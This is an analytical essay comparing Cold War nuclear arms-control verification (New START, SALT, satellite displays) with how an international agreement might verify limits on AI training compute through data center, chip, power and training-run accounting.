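New START also had gaps. After inspectors named a base, the host had an hour to stop movement there, and Morić and Korda report that this was often long enough for Russia to drive its mobile launchers out. Inspectors could not enter warhead storage sites, and they no longer watched factory gates. Instead, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New START Treaty*, the owner had to give notice within 48 hours of a treaty-limited item leaving a production facility.

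### The proposal for cooperative technical means

Inspectors are unlikely to return soon, so Morić and Korda propose using satellites to do much of the inspectors' work. Their report details the Federation of American Scientists' plan for "cooperative technical means", under which the United States and Russia would keep New START's limits, resume exchanging data and refrain from interfering with each other's satellites. Each country would also display weapons to the other's satellites on request.

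Morić and Korda take SALT II as their main precedent. Neither SALT agreement provided for short-notice inspections, though Morić and Korda write that both did, so the precedent is closer to their proposal than they suggest.

The requesting side would choose a silo and a time, and the host would open the door as a satellite passed. Submarine crews would open the hatches in port. To count warheads, the host would uncover the front section of a selected missile and show its re-entry vehicles. Morić and Korda acknowledge that these displays would leave some uncertainty.

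| Question | Proposed measure | Remaining uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Does a silo or submarine tube hold a missile? | Open the door or hatch | A decoy or covering might look like a missile, or hide one |
| How many mobile launchers are there? | Paint codes or other markings on those at base | Some could be on patrol or hidden elsewhere |
| How many warheads are on a missile? | Uncover the re-entry vehicles | Satellites could not tell a nuclear warhead from a decoy |
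| Have warheads left storage? | Use radar satellites to look for tracks or displaced chains on access roads | Small transfers might escape notice |

Commercial satellite images can be too coarse to identify military equipment. Morić and Korda examined an image of a submarine with open hatches, taken at 30-centimetre resolution, and could not tell whether five round shapes were missile canisters or protective water seals. Some American B-52 bombers have fins that mark them as nuclear-capable, but each fin is about 30 centimetres long and would fill only one pixel in such an image. Government satellites can produce sharper images. In 2019 President Trump posted a classified photograph of an Iranian launch site, which outside analysts traced to a KH-11 satellite with a resolution of 10 centimetres or better.

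Even a perfect satellite image would show only one moment. A Sandia National Laboratories study from 2000 estimated that crews took about 12 hours to load an SS-18 into its silo. A country could therefore load one unseen between passes unless its rival's satellites passed more often than every 12 hours. Morić and Korda cite simulations in which commercial satellites already pass often enough.

Counting re-entry vehicles from orbit seems the weakest part of the plan. New START inspectors could keep the front section in sight while the host moved it, to make sure nobody removed anything. Under the proposal, a crew would take off the cover with no foreign inspector present, and might be able to take off a re-entry vehicle too. Morić and Korda answer that the host would learn which missile to uncover too late to alter it. That would require very short notice, but they also want enough flexibility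 to avoid disrupting operations. Their argument that satellites could make more checks each year than inspectors did is more convincing.

They claim at one point that full cooperation could give the same transparency as New START, but elsewhere accept that the chance of detecting cheating would be lower at first. The second statement is easier to defend, because the host of a display decides what to uncover and satellites cannot test for radiation inside a re-entry vehicle.

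### New START without inspections

New START provides an unplanned test of monitoring without inspectors. The United States and Russia paused inspections in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed them, and in early 2023 they also stopped exchanging data.

The Deep Cuts Commission, a group of American, Russian and German experts, judged that satellites and other national means were probably enough to monitor the limits of 700 deployed missiles and bombers and 800 launchers and bombers, deployed or not. But it thought the limit of 1,550 warheads would be harder to monitor without notifications and inspections.

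The U.S. State Department's *Report to Congress on Implementation of the New START Treaty* (2025) found no breakout, but judged that Russia "may have exceeded the deployed warhead limit by a small number" for part of 2024. The Federation of American Scientists points out that this assessment came from national technical means. American analysts could therefore estimate the Russian total quite closely, but could not tell whether it exceeded the limit.

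Morić and Korda treat this as evidence that remote monitoring can detect significant violations for at least two years after inspections end, but it only partly supports that claim. The State Department did not report any large violation caught by satellites, so the episode does not show how well satellites would detect one. Analysts also started with years of Russian declarations and inspection results, which become less useful as Russia replaces its missiles and changes their warhead loads. A new agreement that resumed data exchanges would slow this decline, but without inspections neither side could check the warhead figures as well as before.

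The gap matters because both countries can add warheads without building launchers. The Federation of American Scientists estimates that Russia could add about 400 warheads to its ICBMs and another 200 to 300 to its submarine missiles. The United States could add up to 400 to its ICBMs and, realistically, 400 to 500 to its submarine missiles, which is below the theoretical maximum. Satellites would probably detect a large buildup, because it would take months or years and involve cranes, convoys and submarines returning to port. They would have much more trouble detecting a few dozen extra warheads loaded during what looked like routine maintenance.

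The State Department acknowledged that some uncertainty about Russia's exact total would have remained even with inspections and full data. It called the possible excess a "serious compliance concern", though it did not find that Russia's noncompliance threatened American national security.

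## Why computing power has no equivalent of a launcher

Cold War verification, with or without inspectors, relied on launchers that each side could find and count. An agreement on AI would probably limit compute instead, because developers make the most capable models by running thousands of specialized chips in data centers for weeks or months. The size of such a training run is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic steps that the chips perform. Some governments have already written FLOP thresholds into their rules. An American executive order of 2023, since revoked, required companies to report runs above 10^26 FLOP, and the European Union's AI Act puts extra duties on developers of models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP.

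A treaty could set a similar threshold. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) works through a case in which the United States and China promise to declare any run above an agreed size. To check that promise from orbit, each government would need to see something that changes when the other starts an undeclared run.

### How missiles became easy to tell apart

Missiles were not always easy to count. Vaynman and Volpe's *Dual Use Deception* describes a 1964 American proposal to freeze ballistic missiles. The United States and the Soviet Union then both launched ICBMs and space rockets from similar above-ground pads, and the Soviet space programme used the same boosters and launch sites as the military. American intelligence had identified the main Soviet space facilities but struggled to tell the civilian rockets from the weapons. Washington therefore asked to inspect both, and Moscow refused.

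By the early 1970s the Soviet Union had moved many ICBMs into silos, while its space rockets had grown larger and still flew from well-known launch centers. Vaynman and Volpe argue that this separation, more than better satellites, let the United States stop demanding inspections in SALT. They may overstate its effect, because a freeze in 1964 would have left the Soviet Union far behind in missiles, so Moscow had reason to refuse it anyway. But they are right that a sharper photograph of a shared launch pad would not have shown whether the next rocket was a missile or a space launcher.

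They explain such cases with two variables. Distinguishability is how easily an outsider can tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones. It depends on what the technology looks like, how states develop and deploy it, and how quickly they can convert it from one use to the other. Integration is how widely the armed forces and the economy use the technology. When integration is high, an inspector who comes to check one thing may learn about many others.

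| | Easy to tell apart | Hard to tell apart |
|---|---|---|
| Few uses | ICBMs after 1970: agreements, at first without inspections | Nuclear technology: agreements with intrusive inspections |
| Many uses | Aircraft and warships: agreements with limited inspections or none | Cyber weapons and recent drones: no agreements |

Compute seems to belong with cyber weapons and drones. Daley, applying the same framework, puts it somewhere between fixed missiles and biotechnology. A large chip cluster is a conspicuous industrial site, but it may serve permitted research, commercial products, intelligence analysis and military programmes at once. An inspector looking for a forbidden run could also learn how fast a country can mobilise its chips and where its bottlenecks are.

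Vaynman and Volpe's data do not show that an agreement on compute would fail. They studied 24 technologies that can serve as weapons or weapon platforms, and deliberately left out components such as microprocessors. They expect that most of the technologies they left out are widely used and have military uses that are hard to tell apart from civilian ones, and they note that no international agreement limits them. They also concede that states had little to gain from limiting these technologies. That would change if governments came to fear large training runs.

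One of Vaynman and Volpe's cases, the ban on chemical weapons, is fairly encouraging. The chemical industry reaches into most of the economy, yet states accepted intrusive inspections to enforce the ban. In their account, states could do so because only specialised military units handled the weapons, so inspectors would learn little about the rest of the armed forces. Compute has less of this protection. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes American plans to have AI organise battlefield information for commanders across all the services, including those responsible for nuclear weapons.

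### Comparing a data center with a silo

| Property | Missile silo | Large AI data center |
|---|---|---|
| Visible from above | Yes | The building and its cooling are; the chips are indoors |
| Single-purpose | Yes | No |
| Fixed | Yes | The building is, but the chips and the work can move |
| Slow to build | Yes | Yes, but a finished site can start a new run without construction |
| Tied to a known amount of danger | Roughly, through the missile type | Only until training methods improve |

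Civilians can already find the largest data centers from above. *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, put an Anthropic-Amazon site at New Carlisle first in November, with about 1,037 megawatts (MW) of power for computing hardware. Colossus 2, a SpaceXAI site in Memphis, Tennessee, had about 946 MW. Both figures exceed the city of San Diego's average draw of about 800 MW.

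Epoch AI often has to infer such figures from the visible cooling equipment. It calculated that the cooling at Colossus 2 could support about 850 MW of computing hardware and the power supply about 900 MW. It could compare these results with a company filing that mentioned 220,000 additional processors on more than 400 MW. A secretive government would not publish such a filing, so an estimate of its sites would be less certain.

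Even with such help, the estimates are rough. Epoch AI reports that about 80 percent of them fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, which for Colossus 2 means between 676 and 1,324 MW. Intelligence agencies can presumably do better. But they would be measuring a site's capacity, which does not show how much of it the operator is using or for what.

A missile silo had one use, but an AI data center can have several. Epoch AI notes that companies may use one to experiment on models, train them and deploy them, and SpaceXAI, Anthropic and Cursor all use Colossus 2. Its roof looks the same whether the chips below are training a forbidden model or answering customers' questions. Converting a silo for a different missile took construction work that a satellite might photograph, but an operator can switch chips from serving customers to training by loading different software.

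The Soviet SS-20 and SS-25 missiles posed a similar problem because they looked too alike for inspectors to tell apart by eye. Fujimoto and Benz recall that inspectors distinguished them by measuring neutrons, since the two missiles carried different sets of warheads. But chips do not change physically when they start training a forbidden model. An instrument inside the building might detect a revealing pattern in the power use or network traffic, but both depend on software that the operator controls.

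A data center stays in place, as a silo does, but its contents can move. Workers can load servers onto trucks, and an operator can move a computing job to another site over a network.

A large data center takes a long time to build, so satellites can provide warning that a country is adding capacity. During the Cold War, silo construction also gave warning of new missiles, because each additional missile needed another launcher. But a country that already has a large data center can begin a forbidden run there without building anything new.

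### How small a large run can be

The arithmetic for a run of 10^26 FLOP is simple. Suppose it lasts 90 days, or 7.8 million seconds, and each chip delivers 4 × 10^14 useful FLOP a second. This is about 40 percent of the peak speed of the H100, a chip that Nvidia introduced in 2022. The number of chips is

10^26 ÷ (7.8 × 10^6 × 4 × 10^14) ≈ 32,000.

If each chip and its share of the server draw 1.4 kilowatts, the run needs about 45 MW.

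Newer chips need less power for the same work. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) estimates that the site's Nvidia B200 and B300 chips have the combined peak speed of 1.112 million H100s. That is 0.85 kilowatts per H100-equivalent, so the same run would take about 27 MW. The company filing implies about 1.8 kilowatts per new processor, so 27 MW would power roughly 15,000 of them. Cooling would add 20 to 40 percent to the 27 MW.

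The table compares the run with three sites, assuming each achieves the same 40 percent of peak speed. The Chinese figures come from Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates* (2026).

| Site | Capacity in H100-equivalents | Share needed for a 90-day run | Power for the run | Time if the run used the whole site |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 1, September 2024 | 100,000 | 32% | 45 MW, at 1.4 kW per chip | 29 days |
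| Colossus 2, August 2026 | 1,112,000 | 3% | 27 MW | 2.6 days |
| Huawei's Horinger site in China, November 2026 | 81,000 | 40% | 67 MW | 36 days |

In 2024 a run of this size would have occupied about a third of the largest site in the world. In 2026 it would take up 3 percent of Colossus 2. The run would draw 27 MW, which is a tenth of the gap between Epoch AI's central estimate of that site's power and the lower end of the likely range. Even with an excellent estimate of the site's power, an analyst could not tell from it whether the run was taking place.

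The run would probably take longer than 2.6 days, because it is hard to make a million chips work efficiently on one model. But even a run four times as long could start and finish between two monthly satellite passes. A satellite had 18 such passes to get a clear view of the silo under construction in the earlier example.

A government could also put up a separate building for the run. It would need 27 to 67 MW, less than the roughly 100 MW at which Epoch AI normally starts tracking a site, though Epoch AI uses a lower threshold outside the United States. Epoch AI says data centers under 100 MW are harder to find and can together use a significant amount of power.

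The chips would not stand out in the world total either. Epoch AI estimates that about 16 million H100-equivalents were operating at the end of 2025, enough for about 500 simultaneous runs of 10^26 FLOP. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together probably had fewer than 4 million of them, so watching those three companies would have left most of the world's AI chips unobserved.

A small violation can therefore matter more with computing power than it did with launchers. Three hidden launchers in a force of 1,600, or about 0.2 percent, would have mattered little. A training run of 10^26 operations would have occupied about the same share of the world's AI chips at the end of 2025, but if the threshold marks a real danger, that one hidden run could be the entire violation the treaty was meant to prevent.

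### The drifting link to danger

Whether the threshold marks a real danger depends on how efficiently developers use their chips. In December 2025 Ho and colleagues estimated in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* that improved algorithms were cutting the computation needed for a given result about sixfold a year. At that rate,

chips needed after t years = 32,000 ÷ 6^t.

A developer could repeat the original result with about 5,400 chips and 7.5 MW a year later, and with about 900 chips after two years.

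The rate at which training becomes more efficient is uncertain. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models with the public methods and data of each year from 2019 to 2025. They found that better data had made training 12 times as efficient, and better model designs had made it 3.7 times as efficient. If those gains multiply, efficiency rose 44-fold in six years, or about 1.9-fold a year.

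| Years after the first run | Chips needed at a sixfold yearly gain | Chips needed at a 1.9-fold yearly gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 32,000 | 32,000 |
| 1 | 5,400 | 17,000 |
| 2 | 900 | 9,100 |
| 3 | 150 | 4,800 |

Patel and Han's runs used at most 10^19 FLOP, a ten-millionth of the threshold. Davidson (2026) points out in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that many improvements help large runs much more than small ones. This dependence on scale may explain part of the difference between the two estimates. It also makes the later figures in the sixfold column doubtful, since some of the gain would disappear as the run shrank. Even at the slower rate, though, the number of chips falls by almost half in the first year.

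MIRVs also made launchers more dangerous, but SALT II limited that increase by capping a new ICBM at ten re-entry vehicles. If better training methods made the same computing power six times as effective each year, the gain would exceed a factor of ten in less than 16 months, with no comparable cap. The other side's sensors could also detect MIRVs during flight tests, whereas a company can test a better training method inside a data center it already has.

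Finding better methods does take computing power. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model in which progress in AI software is proportional to

(research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45,

and concludes that this favours regulating the compute that companies use for research. In the model, halving that compute would cut the rate of progress to 73 percent of what it was, so the threshold would drift more slowly but still drift. Monitors would also have to separate research from everything else the chips do, which is harder than looking for one large run.

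Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gave a sign of the drift in December 2026. Its chief science officer stated in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had taken less than 10^26 operations to train, and many had taken considerably less. If a treaty had required developers to declare training runs above 10^26 operations, Anthropic could have trained most of that year's models without declaring them.

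The next day, in *backslashN's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong, the pseudonymous user backslashN (2026) called this "really bad news" for most proposed agreements that rely on verifying compute. backslashN gave the example of Plan A, a proposal to publish advances in algorithms on the assumption that monitors could watch every cluster large enough to exploit them. If small clusters are enough, publishing the advances would help anyone the monitors had missed.

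Vladimir Nesov replied to backslashN that Anthropic's statement covered most of its models and that the strongest had probably needed more compute. He guesses that an early version of Fable, Anthropic's most capable line, took 3 × 10^26 FLOP and that new methods have since tripled efficiency, so matching it would still take 10^26. The correction is fair, but it leaves very little margin, because another tripling of efficiency would cut the requirement to about 3 × 10^25.

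Negotiators could write a treaty whose threshold falls as methods improve. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) says that an ideal threshold would be updated in this way. However, a lower threshold covers many more ordinary runs. The chips operating at the end of 2025 could have performed about 500 runs of 10^26 FLOP at once, or 3,000 runs a sixth of that size. The parties would also have to agree on how much efficiency had improved, even though each would want to keep its best methods secret.

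### Computation after training

Models can also become more capable after training, because many perform better when they use more computation on a task, for example by working through a problem at greater length. Tillman (2026), in *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling*, reports that some now keep improving when given far more computation than they used on any task in training. A model trained below the threshold could therefore pass its safety tests and later do something dangerous because its owner gave it far more computing power. For this reason, Daley treats training compute as a useful near-term warning indicator and expects that monitors will have to change what they watch.

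The computation for this comes from the same data centers, and the supply is growing quickly. Li estimates in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the world's capacity to run AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. A treaty that counted only raw capacity would have missed much of that growth.

### Split runs and copied models

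Launchers are easy to add up because each one counts wherever it stands. To measure a training run split across several sites, a monitor must first know which sites belong to it. If a developer divided the 45 MW run equally among ten sites, each would need about 3,200 chips and 4.5 MW. Daley describes this as a problem of accounting and attribution, since the sites might belong to different firms or lie in different countries. A monitor could know about all ten and see nothing unusual at any of them. Splitting a run can slow it, however, because the chips must exchange results over long distances.

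A developer can also split a run over time. If it trains a model with 8 × 10^25 FLOP, stops, and adds another 5 × 10^25 six months later, the model has used 1.3 × 10^26, but neither period of training exceeds the threshold. Nesov thinks that OpenAI and Anthropic already continue training earlier models this way, for ordinary commercial reasons. An agreement would need a counting rule for such cases, and monitors would need the developer's records to apply it.

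Once training ends, the model is a set of files. A model with a trillion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), each stored in two bytes, would fill two terabytes, and a connection of ten gigabits a second could copy it in under half an hour. Satellites could observe a country moving its missiles or cutting up its old submarines, but they cannot detect a file transfer. Monitors could watch a developer delete a forbidden model and still not know whether another copy existed.

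Detection therefore has to come early. Daley argues that a system that discovers a training run only after the developer has trained and copied the model gives the other side information but no warning. The Soviet Union could still agree to demolish the Krasnoyarsk radar after years of argument, but no comparable remedy exists for a model that has already spread. Its owners would still need chips to run it, so a limit on chips could restrict how many copies they ran at once.

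### Where scarce chips still help

Defenders of compute limits can reply that a large training run still takes rare chips, a lot of electricity and enough time for someone to notice. Daley calls such a run "a reasonably visible industrial event" that can leave evidence before the model is finished. Baker is optimistic only about verifying training that uses thousands of highly specialised chips, and only with substantial preparation and access for inspectors.

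The reply is convincing for the very largest runs. Nesov guesses that Anthropic's next, bigger model will take about 1.5 × 10^27 FLOP. Training it in 90 days would require about 480,000 H100-equivalents and 410 MW, or 43 percent of Colossus 2. Few sites could do this, and satellites can find them during construction. Huawei's Horinger site would need about a year and a half, even using all its chips.

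It also partly holds for a run of 10^26 FLOP in a country that is short of good chips. The run would occupy 40 percent of Horinger for three months, so the operator would have to stop or postpone a lot of other work, and the people affected might talk about it. In a country with several sites the size of Colossus 2, the same run could fit into spare capacity.

The advantage also shrinks with time. According to Epoch AI, the record size for a site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, or about 3.3-fold a year. If that continues and efficiency improves sixfold over the same year, the share of the largest site needed for a given result will fall about twentyfold. The result that would take 43 percent of Colossus 2 today would then take about 2 percent of the largest site.

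## What could be counted instead of a launcher

No single object can be counted for compute as launchers were for missiles, so researchers have looked for several that might serve together. Baker made the first close study of the nuclear analogy in 2023 and suggested tracking AI chips much as inspectors track nuclear material. Later proposals also start from compute, and *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research institute RAND, explains this choice. Accounting for electricity, algorithms or data would be more intrusive than accounting for chips, because electricity has too many other uses and algorithms and data take up too little space to find.

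According to the *Summary* (2026) from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit, a verifier benefits from knowing where the chips are, how their owners use them and what the resulting AI systems can do. An analyst who knew a silo's location and type could roughly answer the equivalent questions about a missile, but with compute each answer needs different evidence.

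| What the parties count | What a government would declare | What a rival could check from outside | What needs access | Closest arms-control rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data center | Location and capacity | Whether a large site exists | Number and type of chips inside | Declared missile bases in the INF Treaty and START I |
| Power supply | Size of the connection and energy used | Rough capacity of a large site | Continuous meter readings | START I's use of throw-weight to estimate warheads |
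| Chip | Serial number, type, location and transfers | Some sales and shipments | Whether the chip is where the register puts it | Identifiers on mobile missiles in START I |
| Training run | Size, code and data | Almost nothing | Whether declared jobs account for the chips' time | The 150-kiloton limit in the Threshold Test Ban Treaty |

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) sorts ten ways of checking compliance by how much cooperation they need. A government could use remote sensing, whistleblowers, energy monitoring, customs data and financial intelligence with little or no help from the country it suspects. It would need permission to inspect data centers, chip factories and AI developers. Location tracking and automatic reporting by chips would require agreement on how manufacturers design the chips. The paper calls the first five methods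 national technical means, which stretches the term well beyond the satellites, radars and listening stations of the Cold War.

### Data centers

The strictest rule on sites comes from *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty for a coalition led by the United States and China. Any cluster with more computing capacity than 16 Nvidia H100 chips would have to be in a declared facility. Governments would have 120 days to locate and gather these clusters, and would then update their registers at least every 90 days. The draft discourages operators from housing AI chips with unrelated computers, citing START I's separation of ICBMs from space-launch facilities as a precedent.

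A large AI data center outside the declared locations would itself be a violation, as with missiles under the INF Treaty, so a satellite could provide useful evidence without showing what happens indoors. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) estimates that satellites can reliably detect sites above about 10 MW, or 10,000 H100s. Smaller sites are harder to identify because they can use the same cooling equipment as hospitals and supermarkets. The estimate is based on one automated classifier, which found every data center above that size in its sample and missed all four below it.

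At 40 percent of peak speed, 10,000 H100s would take about nine and a half months to perform 10^26 operations. If the site's owner made no effort to hide it, a rival would have that long to find it. A government trying to hide a site might build underground and pump the heat into a large body of water, as Wasil and colleagues suggest. Koopmanschap and Barten accept that nobody could then rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents. The largest of these could finish the same run in a month.

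Inspectors at a declared site would have to do more than count. Using methods that Baker adapts from nuclear inspections, they would compare the building with its declared plans to look for secret rooms, check serial numbers in the server rooms, and watch the exits so that staff could not move chips out of a room before the inspectors reached it.

### Electricity

Wasil and colleagues suggest using a site's energy consumption to estimate how much computing it does. A foreign government might obtain the figures through espionage or place measuring devices on the grid. A steady load of 10 MW would be visible to the local utility, but smelters, paper mills and chemical plants draw power in a similar way. So do the 137 cryptocurrency mines that American officials have identified, with a combined capacity of about 10,275 MW. A load of 100 kW would not stand out among millions of ordinary commercial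 customers, and a government could hide a much larger one by putting the data center inside a power plant.

Electricity is more useful as a check on other declarations. START I used a missile's lifting capacity to estimate how many warheads it might carry, and a site's power supply similarly limits how many chips it can run. Estimating that limit requires knowing which chips are inside. Baker and colleagues would therefore put sensors next to the chips and compare the readings with the jobs the operator declared. If the declared jobs explained only 70 percent of the computing implied by the readings, the operator would have to account for the rest.

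### Chips

Chips are the closest equivalent to a launcher that the researchers have found. They are physical objects that can carry serial numbers, and very few companies can make the best ones. Koopmanschap and Barten note that three firms supply the high-bandwidth memory, only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced lithography machines, and TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all advanced processors. Inspectors could track each new chip from the factory to a declared data center.

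Scher and colleagues would require 14 days' notice and official approval before anyone moved chips from a declared cluster. A broken chip would count as a working one until officials certified its destruction. SALT II had a similar rule for missile launchers, counting those in storage until their owner had dismantled them.

Chips differ in speed, so the draft converts them to H100-equivalents, each worth 989 trillion operations per second at 16-bit precision. This counting rule supports the draft's ban on training runs above 10^24 FLOP. At 40 percent of peak speed, a cluster of 16 H100s, the largest allowed outside a declared facility, would take about five years to reach that total. To stop operators from splitting up a larger cluster, the draft adds together chips in one place and chips joined by fast connections. It also limits total memory.

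Inspectors would not have to examine every chip on the register. In Baker's scheme, they choose serial numbers at random and the operator has to produce those chips. The number they need to choose is approximately

n = ln(1 − p) ÷ ln(1 − M/N),

where N is the number of chips on the register, M is the number missing and p is the desired chance of detection. Suppose the register lists 20.2 million chips and a government has diverted 32,000, enough H100s for a 90-day run of 10^26 FLOP. For a 90 percent chance of picking at least one missing chip, inspectors would have to ask for about 1,450. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that civilian nuclear material does not go into weapons, verifies about 25,000 tamper-proof seals a year, so the workload looks manageable.

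This sampling cannot detect a chip that nobody registered. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI counted 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide. Epoch AI could name the owners of 15.7 million, but the data centers it had identified held only 15 percent of the total. It was looking only for large sites, and governments have customs and intelligence records that it lacks. Even so, Koopmanschap and Barten expect around a million chips to remain unaccounted for. If those were as fast as H100s, they could carry out about 30 such runs at once.

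A register also needs someone with the authority to demand it. In *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, Krawec (2026) looked for AI equivalents of 24 IAEA tools. Krawec rates detailed hardware inventories as having low feasibility for now, because no central body can compel companies to submit them, and would rather start with a public database of news, patents and shipping information. Domestic production would make a register harder for rivals to verify. Huawei designs its own AI chips, so Washington would depend partly on Chinese records or on inspectors in Chinese factories. Koopmanschap and Barten leave open how each country would check the other's tracking.

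### Training runs

Counting training runs would come closest to what an agreement is meant to limit. Scher and colleagues would let developers train freely up to 10^22 FLOP and would ban runs above 10^24. For runs between those limits, a developer would have to submit its code and data and get written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. The draft compares these limits with the Threshold Test Ban Treaty. The rules are similar in form, but seismic stations can detect an underground explosion from another country, while a training run produces no comparable signal.

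*Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 Oxford report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, concludes that even spying and hacking could not give a state reliable knowledge of everything a rival computes. It proposes installing verification hardware in data centers. For each job, the hardware would produce a cryptographic commitment, a short string that fixes the code and data without revealing them. The operator would later send the files to a neutral data center that both governments had built and secured together. Computers there would confirm that the files matched the commitments and run the other government's tests on them. Only the results would leave the building. New START inspectors worked under a similar restriction when they counted re-entry vehicles through a cover that hid the design.

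The commitments could come from security features already present in some AI chips or from new devices in the network equipment. Harack and colleagues prefer both to redesigned chips, which would take years to replace the old ones and which a suspicious government could not fully inspect. They judge that rules on data center computations cannot be verified today but could be within five years of serious effort.

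Baker and colleagues are more cautious about the existing features, which they expect skilled attackers to break. For redundancy, they describe six largely independent layers of verification, based on chip security, network taps, sensors, whistleblowers, staff interviews and national intelligence. Governments could begin with the last three fairly soon, but nobody knows how well these would work against a state that picked loyal staff and kept the group small. The technical layers still need much more development.

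Scher and colleagues would start without waiting for that work, by stationing inspectors with the chips. The operator would have to switch off any chip if the inspectors could not tell what it was doing. Switching chips off is probably the most dependable method anyone has proposed, since a monitor can confirm that a chip has no power without understanding its software, but it would also stop any lawful work the chip was doing.

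### Where the proposals differ

The proposals differ most in how small a training run must be detectable. Of the eight that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, four cap the size of training runs. The lowest cap is 10^24 FLOP, and the highest, which two of them share, is 10^27 FLOP. The figures in the table are based on H100s running at 40 percent of peak speed and drawing 1.4 kilowatts each.

| Largest permitted run | Chips for a 90-day run | Power | Likely visible to satellites? |
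|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | 320 | 0.45 MW | No |
| 10^25 FLOP | 3,200 | 4.5 MW | Probably not |
| 10^27 FLOP | 320,000 | 450 MW | Yes |

The parties could reasonably count data centers if the limit were 10^27, but a limit of 10^24 would require them to account for nearly every AI chip. Scher and colleagues chose the lower figure because nobody knows how much training makes a model dangerous and training methods keep improving. Baker and colleagues consider only work that occupies thousands of chips for months, partly to keep inspectors away from small users. They doubt that any fixed limit can hold indefinitely, and see verification as a way to understand the newest models and prepare defences before others can copy those models.

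Earlier papers mostly listed methods. In 2026 Koopmanschap and Barten asked at what size each method stops working, and found that the proposals focused more on chips already under supervision than on hidden ones. Anthropic's later disclosure about its smaller training runs made hidden chips more worrying, because governments may now want lower limits, and satellites are least useful for enforcing those.

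### A type rule for data centers

SALT II counted every missile of a type as MIRVed once its owner had tested one with MIRVs. A similar rule for compute would treat every data center above a stated size as capable of a forbidden run unless its owner showed otherwise. The 16-chip rule in the draft by Scher and colleagues comes close to this, since it applies whatever the chips are doing. But it requires only that the owner declare the site and accept monitoring, whereas SALT II counted each launcher against a ceiling.

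Suppose a treaty sets a ceiling for each country of 500,000 H100-equivalents at sites capable of large training runs, and counts every site with more than 10,000. One country has ten sites of 100,000 each. It trains models at three of them and serves customers from the other seven.

The rule counts 1,000,000 H100-equivalents against the country, although only 300,000 are training anything, so the country must close five sites. If it keeps the three that train models, it loses five of its seven commercial sites. Even if it gives up training altogether, it must still close two commercial sites. Scher and colleagues put the price of 16 H100s at about $500,000 in 2025, so the chips at five closed sites would have cost roughly $16 billion.

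Moscow accepted an overcount of this kind for the missile silos at Derazhnya and Pervomaysk, but the consequences were purely military. Closing a commercial data center could interrupt services that hospitals, banks and other businesses rely on. The country with the larger AI industry would lose the most, so it would have a strong reason to reject the rule.

Owners would therefore want a way to prove that a site was harmless. SALT II exempted a bomber if it had a visible difference that kept it from doing a heavy bomber's job. For a data center, the difference might be slow connections between the chips, which would hamper a large training run more than many small, separate tasks. But satellites cannot see the cables, and an operator could replace them after the inspectors left. The exemption might also stop working as training methods improve. Harack and colleagues deliberately assume that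 developers will be able to train models across distant sites with little loss of efficiency. If so, slow connections would be much weaker evidence that a site was harmless.

A more practical version would use size to decide which sites inspectors may visit, without counting those sites toward a limit. Baker's rough calculation suggests that inspections would be fairly cheap. Even if AI chips produced all the world's output and each chip examined put 100 out of use for a day, the interruptions would cost about 0.006 percent of that output. Baker puts the equivalent cost of nuclear inspections at 0.002 percent. Governments could also copy a concession from the nuclear talks, in which the nuclear-armed states opened their civilian plants to the IAEA so that other countries would not fear a commercial disadvantage.

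The number of inspections would depend heavily on the size threshold the parties chose. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a 2023 estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centers above 10 MW worldwide, which is similar to the 700 or so facilities that the IAEA safeguards. The estimate for data centers above 0.1 MW is 10,000 to 30,000. Many of these data centers have no AI chips, but inspectors might have to visit some of them to find out. With a high threshold, however, a government could stay below it by spreading its chips across smaller sites. Under a limit of 10,000 H100-equivalents per site, for example, it could have 99,000 across eleven sites of 9,000 each, and none of the sites would count.

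### Dividing the work

A government that wants to cheat will look for the method least likely to be detected. Baker and colleagues conclude that a verification system is therefore about as good as its weakest part. If inspectors had a 95 percent chance of catching a forbidden run at a declared site but only a 40 percent chance of finding a hidden site, a careful violator would use a hidden site, and the system's chance of catching the violation would be close to 40 percent.

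IAEA inspectors in Iraq concentrated on declared facilities. After the Gulf War of 1991, they discovered that Iraq had come close to building a nuclear weapon, partly by working in buildings next to those facilities. According to Baker, the agency's later investigations of secret sites in Syria, North Korea and Iran began mainly with tips from national intelligence services. States also gave inspectors wider powers to follow up such tips, because seeing a suspicious building from outside could not establish what was happening inside.

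Chip records could make the search for hidden sites easier. If inspectors tracked every new chip from the factory, a secret data center could use only chips that its owner had already hidden when the agreement began. Koopmanschap and Barten observe that most of the search would then happen in the first months or years. The search would still be the hardest part of the system, since many existing chips have no publicly known location.

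Satellites could do part of that search without anyone's permission, which matters if the suspected government refuses inspectors. They would be good at finding undeclared sites above about 10 MW that nobody had carefully hidden, and they could show that a declared site was larger than its owner admitted. That would be enough to police a rule about where large data centers may be located, but a limit on training would also require a reliable chip register and either inspectors or trusted equipment inside the buildings.

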